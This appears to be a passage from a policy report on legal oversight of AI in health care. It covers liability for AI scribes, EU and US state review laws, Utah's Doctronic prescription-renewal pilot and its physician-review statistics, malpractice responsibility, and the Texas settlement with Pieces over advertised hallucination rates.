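NHS trusts and primary care providers have a duty of care to their patients that they cannot delegate. If nobody can establish which party is liable, or if the supplier has too little insurance, the trust or practice may have to pay the claim. It can then try to recover the money from the supplier, which is easier if the contract sets out each party's responsibilities. A hospital that writes its own templates for an AI scribe may take on some of the supplier's responsibility, because a bad template can cause omissions in every note that uses it.

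Suppose an AI scribe leaves out a penicillin allergy, the doctor signs the note, and another doctor prescribes penicillin. The first doctor may have to explain to a professional regulator why they missed the omission, while the patient's claim would probably be against the trust. The supplier may pay nothing unless the trust can show a defect or a breach of contract, and the recording of the consultation may have been deleted by then.

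### Making oversight possible and carrying it out

European and British rules divide oversight between the people who build software and the people who use it.

| | Duty to make oversight possible | Duty to carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, for medical devices from August 2028 | The provider must design for it (Article 14) | The hospital must assign competent, trained people with authority (Article 26) |
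| GDPR Article 22 | None specific to software design | The organisation needs real human involvement or a legal exception |
| NHS England guidance on scribes | Suppliers must add safeguards against misuse | The clinician must check every output, and the board must assure itself that the arrangements work |

A provider can demonstrate before sale that its system allows human oversight, by showing an inspector the edit button, the links to sources and the list of known limitations. Clinicians then have to check every draft, often when they are tired and have patients waiting, and a signature is poor evidence that they did. The AI Act requires hospitals to appoint suitable people for oversight, but none of its provisions require a particular doctor to read a particular draft. NHS England does tell clinicians to read drafts, but only in guidance, and it sets no standard for how many errors they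 should catch.

The division also allows each party to blame the others. A developer can say that its software showed the source of every sentence and that the doctor didn't look. The doctor can say that the hospital allowed no time to look, and the hospital can say that it bought a certified product and trained its staff.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it *effectively*, and that word could narrow the gap. A provider probably can't know whether oversight is effective without testing people as well as software. In the paediatric discharge trial, clinicians had every power that Article 14 describes for a single draft, since they could read, change or discard it, but they still missed most of the wrongly expanded abbreviations. If a provider's own tests produced a similar result, a notified body could reasonably ask for a different design, such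 as software that leaves ambiguous abbreviations as the doctor wrote them.

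## US state laws that require, reward or waive review

The FDA regulates medical software, but US states license clinicians, so state law largely determines when a clinician must review AI-written text and who is responsible for it. California exempts providers from a disclosure rule if they review AI-written messages. Texas and Illinois require review for some uses. Utah has waived part of its licensing law so that software can eventually renew prescriptions before a clinician reviews them.

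### California, Texas and Illinois

California's Assembly Bill (AB) 3030 (California Legislature, 2024) took effect in January 2025. It applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write messages about a patient's clinical information. Each message must include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed it.

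California's disclaimer exemption gives hospitals a reason to have somebody read each message, but the law sets no standard for how carefully. Physicians in Biro's simulated inbox often sent faulty drafts unedited, and in California those replies could have gone out without a disclaimer if the physicians had read them. Patients who knew that software had written a reply might have questioned it, so the exemption removes a safeguard from messages that can still contain errors.

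The Medical Board of California (2024) supported AB 3030 and has jurisdiction over most physicians who violate it. The law firm Duane Morris's summary, *California Passes Novel Law Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* (2024), notes that the bill lists no specific penalties. The Board would have to rely on its general disciplinary powers.

Texas's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they act within the scope of their licence, no other law prohibits the use, and they review all records created with AI in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. They must also tell patients that they use AI for diagnosis, even if they have reviewed the output.

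The bill introduced in the Texas Legislature was stricter than the final text. It covered AI used for "diagnostic or other purposes" and would have required practitioners to check that the information was accurate before entering it in the patient's record. The final text relies instead on the Board's standards, which call for complete and timely records but don't explain how to check a draft against its source. Because the final text concerns diagnostic use, an AI scribe that only writes up the visit may also fall outside it.

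Illinois adopted its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act in August 2025. A therapist may use AI for scheduling and for drafting therapy notes, but remains fully responsible for the output. AI may draft a treatment plan only if a licensed professional reviews and approves it. It may not make therapeutic decisions on its own, and it may not hold therapeutic conversations with clients, even if a therapist reads the transcript later. A therapy service designed like g-AMIE, in which software talks to the patient and a clinician signs off afterwards, would probably be illegal in Illinois.

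| | California AB 3030 | Texas SB 1188 | Illinois therapy law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | Any licensed or certified health care provider | The practitioner using the AI | The licensed therapist |
| What counts as review | Reading and reviewing the message | Review that meets the Medical Board's records standards | Review and approval of the recommendation or plan |
| If nobody reviews | Lawful with a disclaimer and contact instructions | Violates a condition of diagnostic use | Unlawful |
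| Penalty | No specific sum; professional discipline | Civil penalties and professional discipline | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| Who enforces it | Medical boards and facility regulators | State agencies and the attorney general | The state's professional licensing department |

The Texas penalties go up to $250,000, but BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, reports that this maximum is for intentionally misusing health information for financial gain. A practitioner who carelessly skipped a review would face a penalty of about $5,000. State agencies must investigate potential violations and can suspend or revoke a licence for repeated ones.

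None of the three laws provides for routine audits of clinicians' reviews. Regulators will mostly learn of a missed review from a complaint, but patients can rarely tell when a clinician has signed a draft without reading it. Even when someone does complain, the hospital may no longer have the unedited draft.

### Laws that took effect in 2026

The Texas Academy of Family Physicians' *New Texas laws require health care providers to disclose AI use* describes a second Texas law requiring disclosure, House Bill 149, one of several state laws passed in 2025 that took effect this year. It has applied since January and covers AI used in health care services or treatment generally. Unlike California's law, it has no exemption for output that a clinician has reviewed.

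California's AB 489, also in force since January, prohibits AI products from implying that a licensed professional is giving the advice. Arizona's House Bill 2175, in force since July, requires a medical director to personally review a claim before an insurer denies it as medically unnecessary, and the director may not rely solely on a recommendation from another source. This is closer to a standard for review than anything in AB 3030, because it addresses how the reviewer reaches a decision as well as whether a review took place. It would still be hard to prove that a director who agreed with the software had relied on it alone.

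Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Many of the bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours medical AI.

### How Utah's prescription pilot works

In 2024, Utah created a programme that lets its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy temporarily waive rules for companies testing AI. Doctronic, a telehealth company, used it to get permission for software that renews prescriptions. The parties signed the contract in October 2025, and the state announced the pilot on 6 January 2026. The state published the contract as the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

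The agreement lists 192 medicines, including vitamins, allergy tablets, antidepressants, birth control, diabetes drugs and blood thinners. The software can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Doctronic also left out injectable drugs.

The patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or label. The software checks a national prescription database for a more recent prescription, then asks the patient about their condition, side effects, other medication, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. It approves the renewal if the answers fit its guidelines and otherwise refers the case to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician, and pharmacists can see that an AI produced the renewal. Each renewal costs the patient $4 (Medical Economics, 2026).

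Physician review becomes less intensive in three phases.

| Phase | Cases | Review by a physician |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, after it has gone to the pharmacy |
| Three | All later patients | A monthly sample of 5% to 10% of renewals |

Some published accounts give different numbers from the agreement. Medical Economics describes the threshold as 250 renewals in each drug class, while the agreement sets it at 250 patients in total. The agreement lists nine classes of medicines, so a threshold for each would mean up to 2,250 reviews before the software could issue anything unchecked. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will sample only 10% of cases in phase two, which would be a far weaker check than the agreement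 requires.

If physicians found no dangerous renewal among 250 in phase one, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level. That assumes they would notice every dangerous renewal. If they caught only a third, as the physicians in Biro's simulation did, the true rate could be as high as 3.6%.

The sampling in phase three would be better at detecting common faults than rare ones. Suppose the software issued 1,000 renewals a month and five were dangerous. A 5% sample would include at least one of the five in about 23% of months, and a 10% sample in about 41%. The patient might already be taking the drug by the time the renewal was reviewed.

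### What the first results measure

In May, Utah released results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Reviewers agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, about the other 9%. They agreed with 69% of the referrals and considered the rest overly cautious.

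These figures imply that the reviewer disagreed with the software in about 15% of all cases, and was more cautious than the software in 6.5% and less cautious in 8.7%. The state welcomes the software's caution. But a patient who can't get a renewal because of an unnecessary referral may run out of medication, which is the problem the pilot is supposed to solve.

Doctronic has publicly cited a higher figure, 97% agreement with human doctors, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Fierce Healthcare explains how a 97% figure in the state's results was calculated. When the first physician questioned a renewal, a second reviewed it, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two approved. This method can only raise the agreement rate, because only the renewals that the first physician questioned got a second review. A second physician would probably have questioned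 some of the renewals that the first accepted.

The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the software had collected. They could notice a drug interaction in the patient's answers, but not a stomach ulcer that the software hadn't asked about. Agreement also doesn't measure how often reviewers catch errors. Measuring that would require a test with known errors.

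Utah set stricter terms for a later pilot with Legion Health, whose software renews some psychiatric prescriptions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Physicians must agree with more than 98% of the software's first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. The Doctronic agreement lists physician agreement as a benchmark but sets no minimum rate. If Utah counted agreement the same way for both companies, neither 91% nor 97% would meet Legion's first threshold.

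After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic itself rated the disagreements between the software and physicians as minor-to-moderate risks at most. Outside testers who tried to trick the software found potential vulnerabilities. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

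### Objections from medical bodies

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. The signers argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision about doses, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who go without this review may stay on outdated treatment for years.

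Speaking only for himself, the board's chair, family physician Alan Smith, gave The Philadelphia Inquirer the example of blood thinners, which are on the list and can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. The American Medical Association has also objected. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk.

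The state refused the demand for immediate suspension the next day. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that the pilot was still in phase one, so a physician approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. Medical professionals had also reviewed the plan before the launch. This was a good answer to the demand for suspension but a weaker one to the board's underlying objection, because phase one is meant to decide whether physicians can stop approving every renewal.

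Doctronic's best argument, made in its proposal, is that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. Software that asks every patient about side effects could well be safer than a tired doctor approving a list of requests. But the results released in May compare the software with Doctronic's reviewers rather than with ordinary renewals, so they can't show this. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch.

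The state has since made some changes. Its presentation to the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, lists outside validation of Doctronic's data, the removal of one drug, and better requirements for health records and continuity of care. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the state has removed several drugs, including one for irregular heartbeats. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also considered, in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), whether to make the pilot conditional on access to the record held by the patient's usual provider. That record could show an ulcer the patient forgot to mention, but only if the provider had recorded it.

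### How the pilot stands

Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in phase one, according to Fierce Healthcare, so the oversight that the medical board wanted was still in place. By then the state had begun an independent review and set up a joint working group with the board. In July, however, Doctronic had told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

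Use has been modest. Nonalgorithmic cites data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published in October. Patients made 2,317 refill requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, about a quarter. That is much lower than the 72% of cases in which the software recommended renewal, but the two figures may count different things. Some patients may have given up or failed the identity check before the software reached a decision.

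The agreement's initial 12-month term ended in late October, with one extension of up to a year allowed. Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available in mid-November, so Utah has presumably extended the agreement.

Utah is also adding pilots. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists projects by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. The new projects include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026). In its presentation, the state asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals.

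Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford who advises the state, warned in March about this kind of growth. According to TechTarget, Mello is concerned that once people have accepted an AI system, its vendor may be able to change it significantly with much less scrutiny. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of Mello's commentary, describes the pilot as a measured step with meaningful safeguards.

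### Who answers for a missed error

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license and discipline US doctors, adopted a policy on AI in April 2024. Under the policy, doctors are ultimately responsible for the use of AI and accountable for any harm. They should be able to give a reason for following an AI's recommendation, and should document why if they depart from it. The policy isn't law, but state boards can use it when deciding whether to discipline a doctor.

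In a malpractice case, an injured patient generally has to prove that the clinician owed them a duty of care and fell below the standard of care, and that this failure caused the injury. The standard is what a reasonably careful clinician in the same field would have done in similar circumstances, so a clinician who misses an error in an AI draft is not automatically negligent.

This could leave some patients without compensation. Clinicians in the paediatric discharge trial usually missed wrongly expanded abbreviations, so a doctor sued over one could argue that most careful doctors would have missed it too. The patient could reply that a common failure to check is still careless, and a court might agree. If it didn't, the patient would have to sue the hospital or the software's developer, and it is unsettled whether product liability law covers software. Mello says in Stanford Law School's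 *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts haven't worked out who is liable when AI causes harm, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

Critics of the Federation's approach say it shifts risk from vendors to clinicians. The developer chooses the model, knows its test results and can correct a fault for every user, while a doctor sees one draft at a time. The policy applies once a physician "chooses" to use AI, but in many hospitals management buys the software and decides how many patients each doctor sees. Provider groups have made a similar argument to the FDA.

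There are still good reasons to hold clinicians responsible. They can question the patient and refuse to sign, and they have less reason to read closely if a careless review has no consequences. But liability can motivate them to catch only the errors they have the time and information to find. It would be fairer to divide responsibility by who could have prevented the error. The doctor would be responsible for ignoring an allergy visible on the screen, the hospital for allowing ten seconds per draft, and the developer for a known fault it didn't disclose.

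Doctronic's proposal cites the Federation's policy in support of the Utah pilot, but the state's agreement divides responsibility differently. Utah agreed not to discipline a doctor who merely lends their name to the AI's renewals and has no direct contact with patients or other providers. Reviewing a renewal is more than lending a name, so the protection arguably doesn't cover doctors who do it. If so, doctors could be disciplined for missing a drug interaction in a renewal they reviewed but not in one they never read.

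Patients keep their right to sue Doctronic, which must also cover the state's losses from any claims over the pilot. Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for its AI, but the agreement doesn't require such insurance or set a minimum amount. Mello thought the contract was unclear about the company's accountability for injuries, and the state has since had the service's terms changed to clarify liability. The agreement exempts the AI from the usual telehealth duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients. Doctronic promises to log every decision, and an injured patient would probably need those logs to prove a claim.

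### The Pieces settlement

States can also take action against vendors over claims they make to hospitals. In September 2024, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarised patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were using it. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. His office concluded that the company's accuracy figures were probably inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals. It relied on the state's consumer protection law rather than any medical rule.

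A rate that low is very hard to demonstrate. To be 95% confident of it, a company would need to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe hallucinations. The Asgari study found a rate of about 650 major hallucinations per 100,000 note sentences, but the two rates aren't directly comparable, because a company can define "severe" narrowly and choose what to count as one output.

Advertised accuracy affects how carefully people review. If a severe error really occurred only once in 100,000 summaries, a doctor who read 20 a day would see one about every 14 years and could reasonably stop looking for them. A hospital that believed the figure might also give its doctors less time to check.

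Pieces denied any wrongdoing and paid no penalty. For five years, if it uses accuracy measures in its marketing, it must either explain what they mean and how it calculates them or have an independent auditor support its claims. It must also tell customers about known or reasonably foreseeable harmful uses of its products. These disclosures would help a hospital decide what its clinicians need to check, but the settlement binds only Pieces. Hospitals that use other vendors have to negotiate similar terms in their own contracts.
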